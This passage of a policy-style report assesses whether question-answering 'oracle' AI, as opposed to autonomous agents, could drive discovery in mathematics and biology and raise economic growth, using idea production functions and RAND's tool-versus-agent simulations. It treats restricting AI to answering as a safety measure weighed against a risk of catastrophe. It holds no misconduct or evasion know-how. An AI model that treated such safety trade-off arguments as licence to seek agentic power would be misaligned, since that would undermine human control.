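OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard read 30 of the papers and thought only seven were relevant. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Those data would make it much easier to judge what a single prompt can't do.

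In August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved an earlier batch of ten well-known problems. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computation at the company's public prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then prepared the papers with the model's help. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, but hadn't spent much on any of them (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

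### Large teams and human guides

The remaining prize problems took more than a single prompt to solve. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Putting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

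If all the agents worked throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about three hours for a typical result in October. The units differ slightly, but the gap is clearly huge. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* in the Hindustan Times. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, but if he is right, a person did part of the search.

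In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A month earlier, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version, one of the few October results that did not follow the company's usual one-prompt procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

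These results suggest that harder problems need more search or more guidance. They don't show that an autonomous team was necessary, because nobody has reported what one model could do with the same computing power and an expert asking the questions. Alpöge's role was close to what supporters of oracles imagine for scientists. The agents in the Navier–Stokes team also had little reason to act in the outside world, since they only needed to produce text and code.

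*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that, of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

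### Why a proof suits an oracle

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. Alpöge's proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote a proof or why, so a false proof fails even if it is persuasive or tells readers what they want to hear. That removes most of the dangers that Armstrong and Yudkowsky saw in an oracle's answers, at least for this kind of question. A theorem about prime numbers also can't harm anyone's health ten years later. All three papers that OpenAI withdrew came from the group without Lean proofs.

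A low success rate is also acceptable when answers are cheap to check. Ten of every eleven problems produced nothing, but this mattered little because wrong answers used only computing time. If each answer had needed a Phase II drug trial at $22 million, one success in eleven would have cost about $240 million.

A computer can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant, though. If a Lean file defined a prime as any odd number, the program would accept an easy proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. People must still read the definitions and judge whether the theorem matters. As of the October release, only 127 of the 372 problems had proofs in Lean, and even the list of summaries ran to about 40 pages.

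Understanding takes longer still. The Riemann proof ran to about 250,000 pages when written out, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026). Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how leading mathematicians are starting to understand a compressed version, which has 76,000 lines of Lean. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians have since signed it. In *Slopocalypse*, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit made a similar complaint about the October papers, describing solved problems as a proxy for what matters, new understanding.

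This is the oracular crisis again, in a field where a machine can guarantee that the answer is right. It troubles mathematicians more than it weakens the economic claim, because an engineer can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works. But the Nautilus article, by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, gives an example where understanding had practical value. Modern MRI machines need far fewer scans than older ones because researchers in the 2000s worked out how to reconstruct an image from much less data. The researchers first had to ask whether this was possible, and the mathematician doubts that current models would have come up with that question.

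### Searching biological data

Biology also has large stores of data that nobody has fully read. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In early October nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

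Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic had said in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

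The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects what we can conclude from the episode. The agents did a very large and fast search, and if people didn't tell them where to look, they also chose a promising question, which an oracle leaves to its users. Either way, the search used existing records, and a scaffold could run a similar one by asking an oracle about each stretch of DNA in turn. Finding out what the enzymes do takes experiments, whichever kind of system found them.

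### Systems that direct experiments

Co-Scientist, a Google system, uses agents to propose biomedical hypotheses, such as new uses for existing drugs, and the hypotheses compete in a tournament. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that researchers later confirmed selected predictions in the laboratory. Because only selected predictions were confirmed, this is little evidence of how often the rest would succeed. An oracle could fill the same role, since the system proposed hypotheses and people tested them.

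A fuller version would be a closed loop, in which each result changes the hypothesis and the new hypothesis determines the next experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence for the whole loop is "still often anecdotal". Biological tests are slow and, unlike a proof check, answer only part of the question, so AI would have to reason over days or months and learn from a small number of noisy results that arrive late.

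An agent faces these difficulties too, and Zitnik and colleagues don't propose letting one run the laboratory. In the research they describe, scientists choose which experiments to run, while AI keeps checking the hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to which result. This closely resembles the cycle Bengio and colleagues have in mind for Scientist AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely cited study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of new materials discovered in a large company's laboratories. In 2025 MIT disowned the paper and said it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the study should be left out of the argument.

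### Whether a language model can originate a theory

All these systems worked on questions within an existing framework. The Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models cannot create a new framework. He builds on the philosopher Charles Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case. For example, a chemist concludes that a drug that kills all parasites will kill this one. Induction draws a rule from many cases. Abduction starts from something surprising and guesses what would explain it. For example, the drug stops working in one province, and somebody suggests that the parasite has acquired a pump that expels it.

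Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack the means for abduction. His example is general relativity. In 1907 Newton's theory of gravity had one known failure, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein instead imagined what a person would feel in an accelerating lift, and concluded that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy infers that AI will need simulated physical worlds where it can try things out.

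This directly challenges Scientist AI, which would weigh theories by how short they are and how well they fit the data. But Newton's theory contained a clue. In it, an object has one mass that determines how hard it is to accelerate and another that determines how strongly gravity pulls it, and experiments had shown the two to be equal to within one part in a billion. If their ratio could have been anything from 0 to 2, the chance of its landing that close to 1 is one in a billion, which Scientist AI would count as a penalty of about 30 bits. Einstein's theory avoids the penalty because it makes the equality unavoidable. However, a physicist could avoid most of the penalty by adding a short rule to Newton's theory that the masses are equal, so the clue was weaker than 30 bits. And, as Zahavy points out, a system can only score a theory after something has proposed it.

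Einstein's own history also supports the case for systems that merely deduce. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because a mistaken assumption about weak gravity led them to believe that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law. This delayed the theory by about two years. An oracle that could follow the mathematics and question the assumption might have prevented most of that delay without making any leap of its own.

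*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), one of several replies that appeared in August 2026, accepts that imagining bodily sensations can be enough for abduction but doubts that it is always necessary. It discusses Farmer's example of recognising that two ideas developed separately are the same. A model that noticed that a parasite's pump works like one in the human heart would be doing this without needing a body. The paper also warns that producing a good hypothesis does not prove that a system reasoned its way to it, and cites tests in which models' abduction becomes unreliable as problems grow more complex.

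*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make the claim testable. It breaks a jump into four steps and tests the first two. A model must abandon its usual answer because the stated constraints rule it out, then find the only answer that fits. Several models did both, but the experimenters supplied the constraints. The paper leaves open whether a model could choose them itself, as Einstein did when he decided which principles a theory of gravity must satisfy.

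The mathematical results don't settle the matter either, because nearly all of them began with a statement that people had written, in a framework that people had built. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of Astra's proofs combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, though a mathematician who co-wrote the later paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that neither induction, deduction nor abduction alone explains where new mathematics comes from. It describes four routes and leaves open whether they count as abduction. On present evidence, Zahavy is wrong if he means that models cannot produce important new knowledge, but he may be right that they have not originated a theory like Einstein's. Finnveden's idea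 of training a model only on old text would provide a fair test of this if the text included physics only up to 1907.

Even a model that can make such guesses will make many bad ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes a small frontier of conjectures that the training data make plausible but don't settle, with far more falsehoods beyond it. The frontier contains both discoveries and convincing errors, and the paper derives a limit on how many discoveries a model can produce for each such error. If one frontier conjecture in 20 is true and the model can't tell which, it will propose 19 false ones for every discovery. Scientist AI is meant to supply honest probabilities, which would at least show the people checking these conjectures how likely they are to be false.

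### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

AI learns most about subjects people have already studied, so it may draw researchers back to those subjects. The largest study of this, by Hao and colleagues in *Nature* (2026), covered 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the publication and citation figures probably overstate AI's effect. Most of the papers also predate today's language models.

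Studies of AlphaFold 2's effect on research have produced conflicting results. Hill and Stein found that papers shifted towards little-studied proteins, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that its users worked on more unusual structures. Mohnen and Gans, however, found that experiments shifted towards familiar proteins. Follow-up experiments on proteins with a known structure rose by 64 per cent when AlphaFold 2 predicted the whole protein well, while first experiments on unsolved proteins did not increase. These first experiments were more often on close relatives of solved proteins, and entirely new kinds of fold became rarer.

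These findings are partly compatible. A biologist can use an obscure protein's predicted shape to write about its function without anyone determining the shape by experiment, so the literature can become broader while the experimental archive becomes narrower. Mohnen and Gans do not regard the follow-up work as waste, since it shows how proteins move and what binds to them, which AlphaFold 2 does not.

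They worry about the next generation of AI, which will learn from the archive. Data on a structure very different from any known one could greatly improve a future model, but the laboratory that pays for the work gets little of that benefit, so it chooses a safer one. An oracle might make the problem worse, because scientists would tend to ask about things it already predicts well. But it could also help by estimating which experiments would most reduce its uncertainty. Those experiments would still need funding, which a public research agency has more reason to provide than any single laboratory.

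### Where an oracle could help now

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the strongest cases for discovery without acting in the world, because the questions are already written down, the answers are text, and a computer can check them. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are nearly as strong, because decades of measurements exist and researchers can check predictions against the observed weather or experiments. People in these fields already use systems that act very little, and the gains are large.

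In genetics and drug research, an oracle could search existing data and suggest what to test next. Testing is the main limit on progress in these fields, so an oracle could replace only some of the work laboratories do. Fundamental physics looks harder. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and physicists would still need experiments to choose between rival theories.

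These results came from oracles in the sense of systems that only answer, but fewer came from systems without goals. AlphaFold 2 and the hurricane model learned to predict measurements, but general models are now usually trained with the reinforcement learning that LawZero wants to avoid. Nobody knows how much of the mathematics a model could have done without that training. LawZero could find out by training its Predictor on text from before October 2026 and testing it on OpenAI's 372 problems, using Lean to check the answers.

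## How much economic growth could better knowledge add?

Discoveries tend to get harder as technology improves, so extra research yields less and less. An oracle that made every researcher ten times as productive would therefore not make people ten times as rich. Economists' equations for this effect can be used to estimate how much an oracle might add to growth. The estimates depend mostly on how fast ideas get harder to find, and on whether AI only helps people or also replaces them.

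### How research turns into growth

An idea production function relates the growth of technology to research effort and to the knowledge already found. A common form is

$$g = \frac{\lambda R}{A^{b}},$$

where *A* is the level of technology, *g* is its annual growth rate, *R* is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers) and *λ* is a constant. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate for ever. If *b* is 1, the same researchers produce half as much growth once technology has doubled, and if *b* is 3 they produce an eighth as much.

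Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated *b* from historical records in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They divided US spending on research and similar work by the earnings of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity now grows more slowly than it did then. The growth each researcher produces has fallen by a factor of 41.

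Growth stays steady only if research effort grows *b* times as fast as technology, so *b* is the growth rate of research effort divided by that of technology. The 2017 draft estimates it at 3.4 for the US economy. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a value of about 3. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite a figure from the published 2020 version that implies a value of 3.1, which is used below.

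The exponent varies widely between fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in the published version of their paper that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year throughout, so *b* for chips is only 0.2. For corn it is between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research is counted. Medicine has no comparable figure, but the trend is similar. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. This yield had risen in the decade before 1985, so ideas don't always get harder to find.

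Nobody is sure why ideas get harder to find, and the reason affects how much an oracle could help. If the easy discoveries have run out, better reading and reasoning won't bring them back. But Benjamin Jones has found that inventors now file their first patents later in life and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn. An oracle that had already read everything could reduce how much they need to learn, which would lower *b*. The calculations below keep *b* fixed, so they may underestimate an oracle's effect.

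US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1950, and Charles Jones attributes half of that to new ideas. Most of the rest came from more schooling, more women in paid work and fewer barriers that kept talented people out of suitable jobs. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but his estimate for research is much higher than Erdil and Barnett's one-fifth. About 0.7 percentage points of the growth from ideas came from a rising share of people doing research. That share can't rise for ever, so some of what an oracle added might only replace growth that was about to disappear.

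### What a one-off gain in research is worth

Suppose an oracle multiplies research effort by 1 + *ψ*, once, and then improves no further. The growth rate immediately rises by the same factor, because *R* is on the top of the fraction. Technology now improves faster, so *A*<sup>b</sup> on the bottom also rises faster than before, and growth slows until it returns to its normal rate. At that point the whole fraction has its usual value again. Since the top is 1 + *ψ* times what it would have been without the oracle, the bottom must be too, and the final level of technology is higher by a factor of

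$$(1+\psi)^{1/b}.$$

The extra growth is temporary, but it leaves technology at a permanently higher level. With *b* = 3.1, multiplying research by 1.9 eventually makes technology 1.2 times as good as it would have been. Multiplying research by 10 makes it 2.1 times as good, and by 100, 4.4 times.

These gains take time to arrive. If technology would otherwise grow at a steady rate *g*\*, the same equation gives its advantage after *t* years:

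$$\left[\,1+\psi-\psi\, e^{-b g^{*} t}\,\right]^{1/b}.$$

With normal growth of 1 per cent a year, an oracle that multiplied research by 10 would put technology 48 per cent ahead after ten years, 70 per cent ahead after 20 and 96 per cent ahead after 50. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *b*, keeping normal growth at 1 per cent.

| *b* | Where Bloom and colleagues found roughly this value | Research × 1.9, in the end | Research × 10, after 20 years | Research × 10, in the end | Research × 100, in the end |
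|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 25 | 4.5 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 | US companies, by most measures | 1.9 | 2.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 3.1 | The US economy | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 7.2 | Corn, by one measure | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The size of the long-run gains depends almost entirely on *b*. Over 20 years *b* matters much less, because a low *b* makes the gains larger but slower to arrive. Charles Jones calculates that after growth jumps from 1 to 2 per cent, an economy loses half of the extra growth in 14 years if *b* is 3, and in 203 years if *b* is 0.2. A field that normally grows faster than 1 per cent, as chips do, would get its gains sooner.

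US research effort has grown by about 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.9 in 15 years and tenfold in 54 years. An oracle that multiplied research by 10 would therefore match the increase from about half a century of hiring researchers at this rate.

A gain that kept growing would be worth more. If the oracle improved fast enough to add 10 percentage points to the annual growth of research effort, technology would grow about 3.2 points a year faster (10/3.1) for as long as that lasted. Bottlenecks make this unlikely for an oracle. In the earlier example, an oracle that did 60 per cent of researchers' tasks for free multiplied progress by about 2.8, and improving its performance on those tasks could not raise that figure. The oracle would have to take over more tasks, and many of the remaining ones involve physical work.

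### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

The most direct estimate of what people would give up by avoiding agents comes from RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulates two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy itself. Sytsma presents these as extremes, not forecasts, and assumes the agents are safe.

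The two worlds produce goods and services differently:

$$\text{Tools: } Y = K^{0.35}(AL)^{0.65} \qquad \text{Agents: } Y = K^{0.35}\big[A(L+\omega N)\big]^{0.65}.$$

*Y* is output, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *L* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of *ω* people. The worlds also differ in research effort:

$$\text{Tools: } R = (1+\psi_{T})L_{R} \qquad \text{Agents: } R = L_{R}+\psi_{A}N_{R}.$$

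Here *L*<sub>R</sub> and *N*<sub>R</sub> are the human and AI researchers. A tool adds a fraction *ψ*<sub>T</sub> to the output of the person who uses it, while each agent adds *ψ*<sub>A</sub> researchers' worth of output without needing a person. In both worlds, research improves technology through an idea production function, which the report writes as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \lambda R A^{\phi}, \qquad \phi = 0.45.$$

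The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy has. If *C* is the stock of equipment and *P* its price, then

$$N = \chi C, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{s_{C}Y}{P} - 0.15\,C.$$

The economy spends a share *s*<sub>C</sub> of its output on computing and loses 15 per cent of its computing stock each year to wear and obsolescence. Higher output funds more computing, which supports more agents, which raise output again. The price of computing also falls by 15 per cent a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. After a "takeoff" year, *χ* also rises as computing gets cheaper. In the most favourable case it rises about 26-fold too, and a dollar of computing then supports nearly 700 times as many agents as in 2025.

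Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different combination from the ranges below.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Output a tool adds to a researcher's (*ψ*<sub>T</sub>) | 0.1 to 0.9 of a researcher |
| Research output of one agent (*ψ*<sub>A</sub>) | 1 to 20 researchers (1 to 10 in one passage) |
| Output of one agent in ordinary work (*ω*) | 1 to 10 workers |
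| Share of output spent on computing (*s*<sub>C</sub>) | 0.3% to 10% |
| Agents per petaflop-day, a standard unit of computing (*χ*) | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Earliest takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Response of *χ* to cheaper computing | 0.1 (weak) to 1 (strong) |
| Change in *φ* if agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Share of output saved and invested | 20% to 30% |

The range for tools has some basis in evidence, since studies have found that AI tools raise people's productivity by 14 to 60 per cent on various tasks. Sytsma describes most of the figures for agents as highly speculative.

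| World | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, agents added 3.8 percentage points a year more to growth than tools did, and output in 2045 was about 3.6 times as high. A few simulations with very high growth pull up the 3.6 figure. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's. In 2 per cent of simulations, Tool World grew slightly faster because agents were few and not much better than people. The gap depended most on how many agents a unit of computing could support, how much the economy spent on computing and how good the agents were at research.

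Sytsma also reports a threshold in the share of researchers that are agents. Economies where the share is below a quarter gain very little, while those where it is at least 90 per cent grow far faster than Tool World by 2045. The report gives this advantage as 15, 25 and 30 points in different passages. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

Much of this threshold comes from measuring agents as a share of researchers. Suppose agents and people are equally good researchers and the number of people is fixed. Total research effort is then 1.1 times the human effort when agents are 10 per cent of researchers, twice at 50 per cent, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. Moving from 10 to 50 per cent therefore multiplies research effort by 1.8, while moving from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies it by five. Growth would appear to have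 a threshold even if every extra agent helped equally. The economies that reached 90 per cent also had cheap and plentiful agents, which did ordinary work in addition to research.

Finally, Sytsma estimates that the other advantages of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current output to justify giving up agents until 2045. The figure is lower for more risk-averse decision-makers, because much of the benefit of agents comes from a few simulations with very high growth. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years. Bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60 per cent of a year's output in the median case.

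Sytsma calls the cost of giving up agents relatively modest, and a rough comparison supports this. At the report's discount rate of 8 per cent, an economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for ever would be worth about 17 years of its current output. The cost until 2045 is therefore about 7 to 17 per cent of the economy's value. Someone who cared only about output and was indifferent to risk would give up agents to avoid a 7 to 17 per cent risk of losing everything. Anyone who valued human lives beyond the output they produce would give them up to avoid a much smaller risk.

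### What RAND's model leaves out about oracles

The estimated gain of 0.2 points a year in growth follows almost directly from the assumption that a tool can never make a researcher more than 1.9 times as productive. In the middle of the range, research rises by a factor of 1.5. With *b* = 3.1, this puts technology 7 per cent ahead after 20 years, which adds about 0.2 points a year to output growth. Sytsma calibrated the range to today's assistants and did not model a superhuman oracle, so the result is not an estimate for knowledge-only AI in general.

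Four other choices also favour agents.

- **Tools never improve.** In the equations, an economy that buys more computing gets more agents but does not get better tools. The tools of 2045 help a researcher exactly as much as those of 2025.
- **Tools help only researchers.** A doctor or factory manager in Tool World gains nothing from asking an AI for advice. If tools raised every worker's productivity by 14 per cent, the bottom of the range in the studies, output would rise by about 9 per cent, three times the whole benefit that the model gives to tools.
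- **Only agents can change how fast ideas get harder to find.** An oracle that had read every paper might also do this. The results are very sensitive to it, since a change of just 0.01 in *φ* moves the growth gap by about one to three points.
- **Agents replace labour in production.** Much of their advantage comes from adding workers to the economy, and has nothing to do with knowledge.

The report's version of the idea production function probably also makes agents look better than it should. Sytsma says that a positive *φ* makes ideas harder to find, but in the printed equation it means that past discoveries help researchers make new ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives *b* = 1 − *φ*, or 0.55. If the equation is missing a minus sign, *b* is 1.45, or 0.45 if the left side should also have been the growth rate. All three values are far below the 3.1 estimated by Bloom and colleagues, whom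 Sytsma cites for the value of *φ*.

A low *b* makes much more difference for agents than for tools. If tools raise research by a factor of 1.9, technology after 20 years is 12 per cent ahead of where it would otherwise be when *b* is 3.1, and 18 per cent ahead when *b* is 0.55. If agents raise research by a factor of 100, technology is 3.5 times as high as it would otherwise be when *b* is 3.1, and about 80 times as high when *b* is 0.55.

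The next table estimates what stronger oracles would add, using *b* = 3.1 and Sytsma's equation for output in Tool World. The lower growth figure assumes no extra investment, and the higher one assumes investment keeps pace with output.

| Research multiplied by | Example | Technology after 20 years | Extra output growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Middle of Sytsma's range for tools | 1.07 | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
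| 1.9 | Top of that range | 1.12 | 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| 2.8 | Oracle that does 60% of researchers' tasks | 1.22 | 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| 10 | Very strong oracle | 1.70 | 1.7 to 2.6 points |
| 100 | Oracle that removes nearly all bottlenecks | 3.46 | 4.0 to 6.2 points |

An oracle would have to multiply research by between 25 and 100 to match the average growth of Agent World. That is hard to believe of a system that cannot run experiments, except in fields such as mathematics where experiments hardly matter. The third row is a more reasonable guess for research as a whole. It would raise growth by a third to a half over 20 years, several times more than RAND's figure for tools and well below its figure for agents. Even this estimate assumes that every laboratory starts using the oracle at once, that its proposals are mostly sound and that people put the discoveries to use promptly.

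Some economists would not call that transformative. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal reserve the word for AI that makes total factor productivity grow at least three to five times as fast, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology commentator. In the third row, technology at first grows 2.8 times as fast, just below that threshold, and then its growth slows. An oracle that multiplied research by 10 would keep growth at three times its normal rate for a little under ten years. Multiplying research by 100 would extend that by only about three years, because ideas would get harder to find much sooner.

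### Models of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review the arguments about whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times as fast as today. They put the chance of this happening by the end of the century at about even. Their main arguments for such growth all depend on AI replacing workers.

The first is about feedback. In their model, output is

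$$Y = A K^{c},$$

where *K* is everything that people can buy more of by investing. Investment also pays for research, which raises *A*. Growth then keeps accelerating if

$$c + \frac{1}{b} > 1.$$

With *b* at 3.1, 1/*b* is 0.32, so *c* must be above 0.68 for growth to explode. If AI can do every job, investment can buy labor too, and doubling *K* roughly doubles output. That makes *c* about 1, so growth explodes.

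If AI did all research but people still did all other work, *c* would be only capital's usual share of about 0.35, because investment can buy more machines but not more workers. The sum would then be 0.67, too low for growth to explode. Growth would explode only if *b* were below about 1.5, which is possible in some fields but well below the estimate for the whole economy. An oracle would be even further from the threshold, because people would still do part of the research.

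The second argument does not depend on new knowledge. Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and ask how fast investment could increase the number of AI workers. They estimate that computing power equivalent to one human brain cost about $15,000. At that price, and assuming software as efficient as the brain, the economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year if it saved and invested at least a fifth of its output. Western countries have saved and invested that much before. The calculation shows that this growth can come from extra workers alone, but an oracle would not add workers.

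Third, they argue that quickly automating a large share of work would raise output sharply, though perhaps only once. This also requires machines to do the work.

A review by Trammell and Korinek covers a wider range of models, whose predictions run from modest acceleration to output that becomes infinite in a finite time. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the growth in these models comes from capital that can replace labour, from automating tasks and from more productive research. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that automating research could be enough for explosive growth under certain conditions, but that tasks that are hard to automate can limit growth even when AI does nearly everything else.

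| Source of faster growth | Does AI have to replace labour? | Could an oracle supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain in research productivity | No | Yes, but growth later returns to normal |
| Complete automation of research | Yes, including laboratory work | Only the thinking |
| Investment in AI workers, with fixed technology | Yes, in most jobs | No |
| Feedback between output and research | Yes, in most jobs, if *b* is about 3 | No |
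| Rapid automation of existing work | Yes | No |

Explosive growth is therefore a poor argument for oracles, unless people use an oracle's answers to build machines that do replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They think many of these fail because nobody has worked out how much growth the supposed limit would still allow. They caution against confidence either way, since the models predict growth far beyond any in the historical data.

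### Who would gain from cheap knowledge

Charles Jones points out that average income depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person, because everyone can use an idea once somebody has found it. Countries can also use each other's ideas, so growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not depend only on what their own researchers discover. A country with no research laboratories could benefit from the malaria ministry's treatment if it had clinics to deliver it and the formula's owner allowed others to use it.

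The difference between tools and agents affects wages even more than output. In both of Sytsma's worlds, labour earns 65 per cent of output. In Tool World people do all the labour, so if better technology raises output per worker by a fifth, wages also rise by a fifth.

In Agent World, people share that 65 per cent with the agents. If the agents do nine times as much work as people, people do a tenth of the labour and earn 6.5 per cent of output. If ordinary capital also grows tenfold, output is ten times as high, so 6.5 per cent of it equals the 65 per cent people earned before, and wages don't change. The rest goes to whoever owns the agents and the capital. People who live on wages would be better off only if the agents also improved technology, which they probably would, or if governments redistributed some of the profits. A worker with no investments could gain more from an oracle that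 raised output by a fifth than from agents that raised it tenfold. Sytsma does not model how people would share the gains, but warns that ownership could become concentrated.

An oracle could still cost some people their jobs. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model an organisation that receives questions at various distances *d* from what is already known. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, so the value of their answers falls quickly with distance. "Geniuses" work out new answers, at a cost that rises slowly at first and then faster. AI geniuses are like human ones but less efficient. The values are

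$$\text{routine: } 1-\frac{d}{q} \qquad \text{human genius: } 1-\eta d^{2} \qquad \text{AI genius: } 1-\eta_{AI}d^{2},$$

and routine workers give no answer when *d* is greater than *q*. The table uses invented values of *q* = 0.25, *η* = 1 and *η*<sub>AI</sub> = 2.

| Distance from existing knowledge | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
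| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Human geniuses are scarce, so the organisation sends them the questions where their advantage over AI is largest, those furthest from existing knowledge. Routine workers keep their old questions at first because organisations are slow to change, but later those questions go to AI as well. Routine workers lose all their work if *η*<sub>AI</sub> is no greater than 1/*q*<sup>2</sup>, which is 16 in this example, so AI could be far less efficient than a human genius and still replace routine workers.

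The AI geniuses in Agrawal and colleagues' model are very close to oracles. They only answer questions that a manager sends them, and their answers are valuable because they improve somebody's decision. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless describe them as independent agents, and say that future research should model AI as a tool that works alongside people. The model implies that people whose main job is to answer fairly standard questions could lose work to an AI that never acts. At the malaria ministry, an analyst who summarises published studies would be more exposed than a technician who handles parasites.

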